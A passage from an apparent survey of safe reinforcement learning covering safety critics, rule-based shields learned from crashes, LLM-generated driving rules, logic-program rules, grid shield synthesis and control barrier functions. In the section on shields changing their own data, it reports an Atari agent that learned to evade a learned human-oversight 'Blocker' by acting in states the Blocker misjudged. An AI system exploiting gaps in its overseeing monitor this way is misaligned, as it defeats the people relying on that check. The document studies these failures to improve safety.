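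Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, look for the point where the situation got worse. Their method, Failure-Aware Retry, lets a robot arm try a task again after a failure. A network estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state, which should rise as the arm gets closer to success. For every sequence of $H$ actions in the failed attempt, the program calculates

$$\Delta V_t=V(s_{t+H})-V(s_t)$$

and blames the sequences with the largest drops. In the chain above, an accurate estimate would fall sharply at the action leading to $s_1$ and change little afterwards.

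The program then spends a few seconds adjusting the policy to make the actions it identified as causing the failure less likely and more promising alternatives more likely. In six test settings, the arm succeeded in 74.9% of episodes, compared with 72.0% when the program attributed the failure to the whole attempt, a small difference for an average over three training runs. Making the alternatives more likely had a much larger effect. When the program only discouraged the actions it had identified, success fell to 61.3%, below the 68.3% the arm achieved by trying again without adjustment.

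Across the simulated tasks, Failure-Aware Retry raised the success rate by 17.6 percentage points over a single attempt, but about 12 of those points came from the extra attempts alone. On three tasks with a real robot, the gain was 11.7 points. The method isn't a shield, because it forbids no actions. It is suitable only when the robot can fail without serious harm.

### How a safety critic passes risk backwards

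A *safety critic* is a network that estimates the chance or cost of later failure after an action. It doesn't need a label for the mistake, because training gradually transfers risk from each failure to the actions that came before it. If failure costs 1 and ends the episode, the critic can learn the lowest risk still achievable after each action:

$$Q_C(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\min_{a'}Q_C(s',a')\Big].$$

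Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The expectation averages over the possible next states $s'$, and the minimum reflects the assumption that the agent takes the safest action from then on.

Suppose a car in state $s_0$ can brake and stay safe or keep going into $s_1$, after which it will reach $s_2$, $s_3$ and then a crash, whatever it does. With $\gamma=0.9$, the risks are:

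| State | Action | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| $s_3$ | any | 1 |
| $s_2$ | any | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| $s_1$ | any | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| $s_0$ | keep going | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 |
| $s_0$ | brake | 0 |

An action that leads to $s_0$ has zero risk, because the car can still brake there. A shield with a threshold of 0.5 therefore blocks the actual mistake, which is to keep going in $s_0$, but no earlier action.

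These values take time to learn. If all the estimates start at zero, the first crash raises only the estimate for $s_3$. A later update can then raise the estimate for $s_2$, and so on back to $s_0$. The discount also lowers the risk assigned to a mistake when the crash comes long after it. With $\gamma=0.9$, the risk is below 0.5 for any action seven or more steps before the final action. With $\gamma=0.99$, it falls below 0.5 at 69 steps.

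Some critics replace the minimum with the average risk under the agent's current policy. If the car keeps going half the time in $s_0$, an action leading there has a risk of about 0.33. The average gives an earlier warning, but the estimates become outdated whenever the policy changes.

In a continuous space, the critic is a neural network, and it can be dangerous if it underestimates risk. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to make cautious estimates and derived an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every stage of training. In their navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, agents failed much less often than with earlier methods and did the tasks about as well. In Bethell and colleagues' car tasks, however, a critic of this kind made little difference.

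*Recovery RL* (2020) learns about dangerous regions from existing data before the agent starts its task. It also trains two policies. One pursues the reward, and the other, the recovery policy, takes over when a violation is likely and steers the agent back to safety. The recovery policy has the same role as the default policy in the masking formula, but acts before every option has become unsafe. The method's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of earlier methods in six simulated environments, and 3 times better on a physical robot.

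### Recent safety critics

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay up for the next $H$ steps. In training, an example $n$ steps before a fall has weight $0.95^n$, so imminent failures count more. Five networks make separate predictions, and the program averages the most pessimistic 40% of them.

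The robot's actions are continuous, so the shield changes an action instead of choosing from a list. If the predicted safety would fall too quickly, the shield uses a linear approximation of the critic to make the smallest change that should prevent this. The shield is also *differentiable*, meaning the program can calculate how a small change in the policy's action would affect the corrected action. The policy can therefore learn to choose actions that need little correction.

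When pushed in simulation, the robot fell less often with the critic than with plain PPO or a learned shield with a one-step horizon. The critic worked best with a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second. With 50 steps, it was harder to train and often too cautious.

Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor, on a robot that received random pushes:

| | New critic | SafeFall |
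|---|---|---|
| Falls missed, flat ground | 8% | 17% |
| Falls missed, uneven ground | 18% | 25% |
| False alarms, flat ground | 7% | 2% |
| False alarms, uneven ground | 6% | 1% |
| Average warning, flat ground | 0.60 s | 0.24 s |
| Average warning, uneven ground | 0.50 s | 0.34 s |

The new critic missed fewer falls and gave earlier warnings, but it raised more false alarms. The percentages are uncertain because the paper also reports an accuracy of only about 60% for both methods, which is inconsistent with the low error rates it reports.

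*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a critic to keep the expected total cost within a budget. If the policy's proposed action would exceed the budget, the shield sometimes substitutes the safest action. Ignoring discounting, suppose the proposed action has an expected cost of 0.8, the safest has 0.2 and the budget is 0.5. The shield then picks each with probability one half, which gives an expected cost of 0.5.

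They prove that if the starting budget $x_0$ is large enough to be achievable according to the critic, then

$$\text{expected cost}\le x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs and $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all state-action pairs. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows the cost to exceed the budget by 2, and an error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20. The bound holds throughout training, but in a continuous space nobody can measure $\Delta$ by testing, because the largest error may be in a state the agent has never visited.

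ProSh's critic combines two estimates of future cost. TD3, the learning algorithm it builds on, uses the lower of two estimates, which is cautious for rewards but underestimates costs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore mix the lower estimate with the average of the two. With estimates of 0.2 and 0.6 and equal weights, the result is 0.3 instead of 0.2.

ProSh was tested on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each. The cost stayed within the budget throughout training in the two tasks with a speed limit, and after a few steps in the two tasks where a robot drove in circles. In the two goal tasks, the average cost was mostly below the budget, but the variation between runs extended above it. PPO-Saute was the only method that was always safe in the goal tasks, but it earned almost no reward. Even when ProSh meets its budget, it limits only the average cost, so individual accidents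 can still happen and recur.

### A working shield changes its own data

Once a shield works, the agent visits different states and has fewer accidents, so the shield's training data become less representative and contain few new failures. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, the agent attempted a catastrophic action in about one in 166 observations at first, and in about one in 100,000 after 200,000 frames. The Blocker was trained on 120 catastrophic examples. At 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting them took around four hours, but at the later rate it would have taken 110 days.

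Continuous human supervision would avoid relying on old data but takes far too long. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in a shorter version of the paper, report that labelling 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours. At that speed, supervising all 5 million training frames would take 500 hours. (They give 125 hours, but 125 is the number of times 40,000 goes into 5 million.)

Separate buffers keep old failures in the training data. Ju and colleagues take 80% of each training batch from the unsafe buffer for this reason. But a buffer can't contain failures that haven't happened yet. Their critic, trained on flat ground, missed about twice as many falls on uneven ground.

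An agent playing the game *Road Runner* found such a gap. Saunders and colleagues counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe, but an agent can score more points by dying there at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for its pursuer. The Blocker failed to recognise this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight.

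After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The rate without oversight was 0.005. They had tested the Blocker on held-out examples before letting it take over, but those came from the same early stage of play as the training data. Such a test measures only how well a shield handles the agent's past behaviour, so it can't show what will happen when the agent learns to exploit the shield's errors.

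False alarms are harder to discover than missed mistakes. A missed mistake leads to an accident, which provides a new training example. When the shield wrongly blocks a safe action, nobody sees what would have happened, so the error can persist. If the program adds blocked actions to the unsafe buffer, the network trains on its own guesses. This also affects ProSh, because the known conditions for a critic's error to vanish include sufficient exploration of every action, even those the shield is meant to prevent.

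The Blocker's accuracy also depends on which agent collects the training data. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), Blockers trained on data from an agent that used a model of its environment matched the human's decisions 20% more accurately on average than Blockers trained on data from an agent without one.

Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back whenever the agent's behaviour changes, or using an agent that deliberately looks for catastrophes early on. A simulator would make the second option safe, but it can produce only the kinds of failure its designers included.

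## Safety rules that cover a class of mistakes

People who investigate an accident usually explain it in general terms, for example that the car was too close to the one in front for its speed. This explanation applies to every combination of speed and gap, including those very different from the recorded accident. Shperberg and colleagues built the *rule-based shield* from such explanations. It needs neither a distance measure nor a trained network, but somebody has to write the rules.

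### From a crash to a rule

In LavaGrid, the environment told the agent which action was catastrophic. In the driving study, the agent learns only that a crash has happened. The method then works as follows:

1. The program pauses training and sends the agent's trajectory (its sequence of states and actions) to a *mistake analysis entity*. This analyst can be a person or a program. In the experiments it was a co-author of the paper, who also received a video of the episode.
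2. The analyst works out which action in which state caused the crash, and returns one or more *safety rules*, written as Python code or logical formulas.
3. The program adds the rules to a database, which several agents can share, and training resumes.
4. Before every action, the program checks the available actions against all the rules and masks the forbidden ones.

A safety rule $p$ is a small shield of its own, with $p(s,a)=0$ if it forbids action $a$ in state $s$ and 1 otherwise. If $\mathcal P$ is the set of rules collected so far, the whole shield is

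$$S_{\mathcal P}(s,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p(s,a)=0 \text{ for some } p\in\mathcal P,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Let $L(s,a)$ be the true safety label, which is 0 for catastrophic pairs. When the analyst traces a crash to the pair $(s,a)$ and returns the rules $P_t$, these must meet two requirements:

1. At least one rule $p\in P_t$ has $p(s,a)=0$, so the shield forbids the observed mistake.
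2. For every rule $p\in P_t$ and every pair $(s',a')$, $p(s',a')=0$ implies $L(s',a')=0$, so no rule causes a false alarm.

These two requirements don't determine how broad a rule should be. A single entry in the tabular shield meets both, because it forbids only the recorded mistake. A rule that forbade every catastrophic pair in the environment would also meet both.

Which mistakes a rule covers depends on the analyst, so the paper defines *equivalence classes* of mistakes in terms of the rules the analyst might return. Two mistakes are equivalent if every possible set of those rules forbids both or neither. After one mistake, the shield therefore blocks the whole class. A more perceptive analyst may produce larger classes, and some mistakes may be alone in their class.

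The guarantee that the agent never repeats a mistake now applies to classes of state-action pairs instead of single pairs, which makes it useful again in a continuous space. If there are 30 classes, the agent can make at most 30 mistakes, even though each class may contain infinitely many pairs.

### A rule for following distance

The most common mistake in the driving study was hitting the car in front. A rule against it already existed in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with the worst case they consider reasonable. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$, during which it may still accelerate at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$, and then brakes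 at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. If the cars travel at speeds $v_r$ (rear) and $v_f$ (front), the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ means that negative results count as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

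Suppose the rear car travels at 20 metres per second and the front car at 15, the response time is one second, and all three acceleration and braking rates are 5 metres per second squared. Then

$$d_{\min}=20+2.5+\frac{25^2}{10}-\frac{15^2}{10}=20+2.5+62.5-22.5=62.5\text{ metres}.$$

The single inequality $d<d_{\min}$ thus covers every gap from zero to 62.5 metres at these two speeds. Because the speeds are variables in the formula, it covers all other combinations as well:

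| Rear car (m/s) | Front car (m/s) | Smallest safe gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 45 |
| 20 | 15 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 85 |

No fixed radius around one recorded crash could reproduce this boundary, since the safe gap ranges from zero to 85 metres.

In the driving simulator, the agent chooses from a short list of actions, so Shperberg and colleagues turned the formula into rules about those actions. One rule forbids speeding up by 5 metres per second if the car would then hit the one in front, assuming that the front car brakes now and the agent's car starts braking one time step later. The paper prints the distance condition as

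$$(v_r+5)-\frac{(v_r+5)^2}{10}<d+6-\frac{v_f^2}{10},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the cars and 6 metres is the length of a car. The signs can't be right. At 20 and 15 metres per second, the condition becomes $-37.5<d-16.5$, which is true at any distance, so it can't separate safe gaps from unsafe ones. The rear car's braking distance should add to the space it needs, and the front car's should add to the space available. If $d$ runs from the centre of one car to the centre of the other, the length of a car has to come off. The condition for accelerating safely is then

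$$(v_r+5)+\frac{(v_r+5)^2}{10}<d-6+\frac{v_f^2}{10}.$$

At the same speeds this requires $d>71$, or a gap of more than 65 metres between the bumpers. This is 2.5 metres more than in the RSS example because the car here travels at its new speed for the whole second instead of reaching it gradually. The error is probably only in the printed formula, since the shield prevented almost all collisions in the experiment.

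A similar rule for holding speed requires a gap of $v_r+v_r^2/10-v_f^2/10$, which is 37.5 metres at these speeds. With a gap of 50 metres, the car may keep its speed but not accelerate. For a car approaching a stopped lorry at 10 metres per second, the formula gives $10+10=20$ metres, the distance at which the danger began in the earlier lorry example. An expert could write this rule after a single crash at 18.5 metres, whereas no distance threshold fitted that case.

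### The highway experiment

In each episode, the agent faced one of six driving scenarios, chosen at random: merging, turning left, making a U-turn, driving on a highway, driving on a two-way road, or coping with another vehicle merging into its lane. It had five actions: speed up by 5 metres per second, slow down by the same amount, change to the left lane, change to the right lane, or keep its current speed and lane. Any collision counted as catastrophic and ended the episode. The rewards differed between scenarios, but all favoured high speed and penalised collisions.

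Shperberg and colleagues added the rule-based shield to PPO and called the result PPO-RS. They compared it with plain PPO, the tabular and parametric shields, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, and PPO with a much larger penalty for collisions. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had a strict cost limit of 0.01. All results come from five runs with different random seeds.

PPO-RS quickly reached a collision rate close to zero. It learned faster than plain PPO and the parametric shield, and ended with higher rewards. The parametric shield performed between PPO-RS and plain PPO in most scenarios, while the tabular shield made no difference in any scenario.

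The larger penalty worked poorly, in some scenarios worse than plain PPO. PPO-Lagrangian usually earned little reward and still crashed often. CPO's results varied the most. It did about as well as PPO-RS on the highway but earned the lowest reward of all the algorithms at the intersection. On the two-way road, it converged to a policy that always hit oncoming vehicles.

The expert needed 28 different rules across all five runs, and between 24 and 26 for each run. Most of them entered the database in the first 40,000 time steps. On average, four followed later, after rarer mistakes that appear as brief spikes in the collision rate. If every crash led to at least one new rule, no run had more than 26 crashes. Checking so few rules takes hardly any time or memory.

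In a second experiment, ten agents drove at the same time. They made almost ten times fewer mistakes in total when they shared one set of rules than when each had its own. This is about what one would expect, since agents that don't share rules each have to make roughly the same two dozen mistakes. Sharing did not noticeably help the agents learn a good policy faster, though it had in LavaGrid. Shperberg and colleagues explain that learning to drive well takes much longer here than learning to avoid most crashes.

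PPO-RS had an advantage in these comparisons because it was given an expert's knowledge of traffic and the simulator, while the other algorithms had to learn everything from rewards, costs or crash records. The experiment shows that two dozen good rules help a great deal, but not that an agent has to crash to obtain them. RSS already covers most of the mistakes the agents made, and the study didn't test an agent that had the RSS rules from the start.

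The main reason to learn from crashes is that they reveal mistakes nobody foresaw. In one episode, two other vehicles collided at an intersection, and the impact pushed one of them in front of the agent's car, which hit it. RSS could predict the first collision but not the sudden change in the vehicle's motion, so it failed to predict a second crash that the agent could have avoided. An expert who had seen this crash could add a rule to be careful whenever other vehicles are about to collide.

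Another main type of mistake was braking when the car behind was too close to stop. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for such a crash, because the rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, not that it is never in one. Shperberg and colleagues wanted their agent to avoid these crashes too if it could.

### What the guarantee depends on

The shield prevents a class of mistakes only if the expert has found the right cause and written a rule that covers it. The method does not check this. If the rule is too narrow, a similar crash will happen again, and the expert then has to correct the rule.

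Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge that human experts can also break the second requirement by forbidding safe actions, but they consider this tolerable as long as it hardly affects the reward. The following-distance rule can easily do this. In the example above, accelerating with a gap of 60 metres leads to a crash only if the front car brakes hard, which it usually doesn't. The rule therefore blocks many safe actions if "unsafe" means that a crash actually follows, but none if it means that a crash could follow in the assumed worst case.

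Somebody also has to choose the worst case that the rule covers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which responds properly will never hit the one in front, provided the front car never brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. Raising this limit from 5 to 10 metres per second squared increases the required gap in the example from 62.5 to 73.75 metres. With no limit, the gap is 85 metres, because the rule then treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set values like this one.

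A rule that is right in one environment may be wrong in another. If a wet road halves the braking of both cars, the required gap becomes 102.5 metres. The agent's observations did not include the road surface, so any rule based on them would treat wet and dry roads the same, and would cause false alarms on dry roads or miss mistakes on wet ones.

The rules can also conflict. Suppose the agent drives at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 15, with another car close behind it and no free lane beside it. The rules for following distance forbid speeding up and holding speed, and a rule against being hit from behind forbids slowing down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided rules that require a car to react to fast traffic behind it, because such rules could require it to accelerate and brake at the same time. When the rules in the driving study forbade every action, the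 default policy picked one at random, so it could repeat a known mistake. Shperberg and colleagues suggest ranking outcomes by how bad they are, but leave this to future work.

Most importantly, a person has to generalise for the shield, by looking at one crash and deciding which features mattered. The learned distances and classifiers were meant to automate this step. Shperberg and colleagues expect the manual work to shrink quickly as new kinds of mistakes become rarer, and the slowdown after 40,000 steps fits this. They left automating the analysis to future work and named *program synthesis*, the automatic construction of programs from examples, as a promising approach.

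### Driving rules written by language models

*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to an automatic analyst for driving. It turns the record of a crash or traffic violation into a rule for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The program first scores how close the car came to breaking the requirement at each moment. With a speed limit of 60 kilometres per hour, for example, a car travelling at 50 has a score of 10. The program finds the moment when the score reached zero and an earlier near miss, when it first fell to 15. It then sends the language model GPT-4 Turbo pictures of both moments and a description of the requirement, and asks for a rule in a simple programming language. A typical rule sets a longer following distance whenever a vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead.

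Sun and colleagues tested the system on eight scenarios: two collisions, five violations of traffic law and one car that got stuck. For each scenario they generated 20 repairs and replayed it with each one, which tests the first requirement, that the observed mistake must not happen again. The share of repairs that succeeded ranged from 15% to 100% across scenarios, and was 30% and 50% for the two collisions. When the model received a text description instead of pictures, the share was 20% or less in all but one scenario.

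One request to the model cost about 8 cents. At a success rate of 15%, a working repair takes nearly seven requests on average and costs about 50 cents, but a simulator has to identify which repair works. The near-miss setting of 15 was the only one of seven that led to a successful repair in all eight scenarios, and Sun and colleagues chose it using those same scenarios.

To see whether the repairs caused trouble elsewhere, Sun and colleagues loaded all 22 different repairs into Apollo and ran 269 standard scenarios. The car finished 253, up from 244 without the repairs, and accidents fell from nine to eight. The researchers attribute the remaining accidents to other road users. The repairs therefore did little harm in ordinary traffic, but with so few accidents to prevent, the test is weak evidence of how well they prevent new crashes. Because the repairs change driving settings rather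 than forbid actions, they don't offer the kind of guarantee a shield does.

In *ADRD* (2025), a language model reads collision reports, which include the recent paths of all the vehicles. It decides whether the driving tactic or the code that implements it was at fault, and recommends changes to a readable decision tree.

Language models have done worse when they wrote rewards instead of rules. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared its method with two others in which a language model wrote the reward code for a driving agent. The agents trained with these rewards had collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930.

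### Rules learned by logic programs

A different approach uses *inductive logic programming*, a form of program synthesis that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. If the positive examples are accidents and the negative ones are normal operation, the rules must cover every recorded accident and no recorded case of normal operation. An analyst's rules must meet the same two requirements, but for unrecorded cases as well.

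In *World2Rules*, Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026) used it to learn rules about aircraft on runways. A language model extracted facts from 300 incident reports, such as which aircraft was landing on which runway, and a vision-language model did the same for images of routine airport traffic. Because these models make mistakes, the program added the cases step by step and dropped examples that prevented it from finding a consistent set of rules. It learned 15 rules, one of which classifies a situation as dangerous when an aircraft crosses a runway on which another is landing.

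The test set contained 44 dangerous cases and 44 safe ones, drawn from 28 real incidents and 10 constructed scenarios. The rules recognised 39 of the 44 dangerous cases (88.6%) and raised no false alarms. Their F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one number, was 94.0%, compared with 70.4% for rules written directly by the language model GPT-4o. With 10 reports instead of 300, the system recognised only 36.4% of the dangerous cases, so it needed far more accidents than the expert in the driving study, who wrote rules after a single crash.

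The program also doesn't guarantee that recorded mistakes will never be repeated. Its last step deletes every rule that explains fewer than a fifth as many incidents as the most successful rule. This removes rules that probably reflect errors in the data, but it can also remove the only rule against a rare kind of accident. Wang and colleagues prove that the remaining rules still raise no false alarms on the examples the program kept, but these rules may miss some recorded incidents.

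People still do part of the generalising here, because experts chose the 13 terms used to write the rules, such as "holding on the runway". These terms turn continuous positions into a few categories, so two incidents can match exactly even if the aircraft were in slightly different places. Hand-written rules using the same terms classified all the test cases correctly, so the learning caused the five missed cases, not the choice of terms. However, the terms include no speeds or times, so they could not express a rule like the one for following distance. According to CMU Robotics Institute's *World2Rules Learns Patterns of Unsafe Aircraft Behavior*, the system could warn air traffic controllers and name the rule that an aircraft is about to break.

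*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repairs safety rules that experts have already written for language-model agents that run code or carry out household tasks. Users label recorded sessions as safe or unsafe. The program finds the sessions that the current rules misclassify, then uses inductive logic programming to suggest which conditions to add or remove. For example, a rule against deleting files might gain an exception for temporary files. On 291 recorded sessions, the revised rules reached F1 scores of 0.98 for code and 0.93 for household tasks, and produced up to 94% fewer false alarms.

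Ma and colleagues' program accepts a revision if it improves an overall score based mainly on F1. A revision could therefore allow a recorded mistake again if it removed enough false alarms. Shperberg and colleagues' method never allows a recorded mistake again, because it only adds rules, but a bad rule stays in the database until a person removes it.

Automatically written rules tend to be too narrow or too broad when they are not checked against recorded cases. In *AgentSpec* (2025), rules written by a language model stopped 95.56% of a simulated household agent's risky actions, but some rules for code fitted their examples too closely, and others were too rigid where the safety guideline was vague. *AIR* (2026) found the same two faults in its generated rules and concludes that people need to check and correct them.

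Rules can also be learned from good behaviour instead of accidents, but such rules tend to forbid anything unusual. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, learned readable rules from recordings of cars on German highways. Agents trained to follow them collided less often than agents with a hand-designed reward. But one rule sets a minimum speed of 20.67 m/s (about 74 km/h), presumably because the recorded drivers rarely went slower. Baert and colleagues used the rules to penalise agents during training, but a shield that enforced this one would forbid a car to stop behind a stationary lorry.

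Engineers still write driving rules by hand where a good formula exists. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) derives five rules from RSS and a simple model of how a car turns. Each rule sets one limit on the throttle, brake or steering of a trained driving agent. Adding these rules without retraining the agent raised its task success by 15% in a test of rare and difficult situations.

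## Computing safe actions from a model of the system

The rule for following distance came from a simple model of how cars brake, and it applied at any combination of gap and speed. A shield can use a model in the same way for other dangers. In any state, it predicts where each action could lead and blocks any that could end in an unsafe state, even if the current state doesn't resemble a recorded accident. Somebody first has to supply a model of the dynamics and specify which states are unsafe.

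A shield often has to predict more than one step ahead, because the mistake can come well before the accident. It has to block any action that makes an accident unavoidable. It can find these actions by checking the whole state space in advance, by evaluating a formula, or by simulating an emergency manoeuvre before each action.

### Dividing the state space into cells

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues compute shields for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. Their main example is a bouncing ball, whose state is its height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent decides whether to hit the ball, but a hit has an effect only when the ball is at least 4 metres high. Each bounce removes a random 3% to 15% of the ball's speed. The shield must keep the ball from coming to rest.

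The program divides the state space into equal cells and works as follows:

1. For every cell and action, it determines which cells the system could be in one time step later, starting from any point in the cell.
2. It marks every cell that contains an unsafe state.
3. It also marks every cell in which each action could lead to a marked cell.
4. It repeats step 3 until no further cell needs marking.
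5. In the remaining cells, the shield allows an action only if every cell it could lead to is unmarked.

This method allows an action in a cell only if it is safe from every point in the cell, whereas rounding a database of mistakes to a grid applies one crash to a whole cell without checking the other points. So if step 1 is correct, the shield misses no mistakes, and coarse cells only make it block some safe actions. But if the cells are too coarse, the unsafe marking can spread until no safe cell is left.

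Step 1 is the hardest, and for some systems no algorithm can do it exactly. JuliaReach, a tool that deliberately overestimates where a system can go, gives a shield that is safe by construction, but it is slow. Brorholt and colleagues instead simulate the system from a few evenly spaced points in each cell. This is much faster, but it can overlook a cell that the system could reach. The results for the bouncing ball were:

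| Number of cells | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 4 points per cell | 2 minutes | a test run failed |
| 900,000 | 16 points per cell | 2 minutes | no failures found |
| 3.6 million | 16 points per cell | 19 minutes | no failures found |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach | 41 hours | safe by construction |

To test the sampled shields, Brorholt and colleagues had an agent choose actions at random for a million episodes. If none of them fails, the failure rate is below about five in a million with 99% confidence, which is strong evidence that the shield is safe but doesn't prove it.

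In an experiment on a voltage converter, sampling too few points hid the fact that the cells were too coarse for the method. With two points along each axis, the program produced a shield that passed every test. With three or four, it found more possible transitions and classified even the starting state as unsafe.

As with the limits on accidents, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in a state. In a model of one car following another, halving the cells' side length raised their number from 190,000 to 1.5 million. A database of mistakes only needs to store the cells where accidents happened, but this algorithm has to process every cell before the agent starts.

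Better coordinates can reduce the number of grid cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) uses the ball's mechanical energy, which stays constant in free fall, as a coordinate and gets a shield of similar shape from a very different grid. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that automatically builds compact shields.

### Learning the model from data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, replace the known model with recorded transitions. They assume that the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. For every grid point $x$ and action $u$, the program calculates a cautious estimate of the probability that the system can stay within a candidate set of states for a given number of steps:

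$$\ell(x,u)=\hat\theta^{\top}\phi(x,u)-\beta\,\sigma(x,u)-d\,L\,\delta.$$

The first term is the estimate from the data, with features $\phi$ and fitted weights $\hat\theta$. The second lowers it where data are scarce. The third accounts for states between the grid points. In it, $d$ is the number of features, $L$ bounds how fast they change, and $\delta$ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The program removes states in which no action has a high enough $\ell$, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. It then checks the set on fresh data, because the original data influenced which set it found.

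Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield, using a grid of 6,000 points, on a modified version of Mountain Car, in which a car must build momentum to climb out of a valley. With both learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, the number of runs without any unsafe step rose from 9 out of 30 to all 30. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with DQN but fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA.

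These results don't test the guarantee. With the 108 features and the grid from the experiment, the third term comes to about 10, even after scaling the features as the theorem requires. Subtracting that from a probability always gives a negative number, so the full formula would block every action. The experiment presumably used a smaller allowance. The method also needs a safe set to start from, a finite list of actions and a state described by only a few numbers.

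Several shielding papers from 2026 still require a finite set of states, including the one on Pranger and Könighofer's library and the one on learning transition probabilities during exploration. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) allows the environment to be infinite, but only if someone provides a translation into finitely many states that preserves what matters for safety. The paper's program samples every state-action pair in a simulator, calculates a range for each transition probability and builds a shield for the worst case within those ranges. In the paper's tests, this shield met its safety target, while one based on simple estimates of the probabilities often missed it when there were few samples.

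The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples per pair of cell and action. For the ball's 3.6 million cells and two actions, even 1,000 samples per pair would require 7.2 billion simulated steps.

### Control barrier functions

A formula can replace the grid if it shows how close a state is to the point of no return. A *control barrier function* $h(s)$ is negative in every unsafe state, and the shield keeps the system where it is zero or positive. If $s'$ is the state that the model predicts after an action, the shield allows the action only if

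$$h(s')\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. For $h$ to qualify, every state with $h(s)\ge0$ must have at least one action that meets this condition. A system that starts with $h\ge0$ can then keep it that way forever.

A train from Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, makes a convenient example. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$, can brake at a rate $B$, and must stop before position $e$. Since it needs $v^2/2B$ to stop, a suitable barrier function is

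$$h=e-x-\frac{v^2}{2B},$$

the distance that would be left over after full braking. Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared and has 230 metres left. It needs 200 metres to stop, so $h=30$. One second later, the value depends on the action:

| Action for one second | Distance covered (m) | Stopping distance afterwards (m) | New $h$ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
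| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 20.5 | 220.5 | −11 |
| Hold speed | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Brake at 0.5 m/s² | 19.75 | 190.1 | 20.1 |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 19.5 | 180.5 | 30 |

With $\alpha=1$, the new value only has to be at least zero, so the train may hold its speed or accelerate at up to 0.48 metres per second squared. With $\alpha=0.5$, the new value has to be at least 15, so the train must already brake at a minimum of about 0.25 metres per second squared. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the train slow down earlier and more gently. Full braking never reduces $h$, so an allowed action always exists.

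Finding $h$ is the hard part. The remaining distance, $e-x$, would not work on its own, because it stays positive long after the train can no longer stop in time. A school physics formula gives the right correction for a train, but there is no such simple formula for a robot with many joints.

### The linear safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoided the search for a barrier function by learning how actions affect a measured quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. If $c(s)$ is its current value and $C$ its upper limit, their model predicts the next value as

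$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a,$$

where a small neural network calculates the vector $g(s)$. Because the prediction is linear in the action $a$, the smallest correction that respects the limit has a simple formula:

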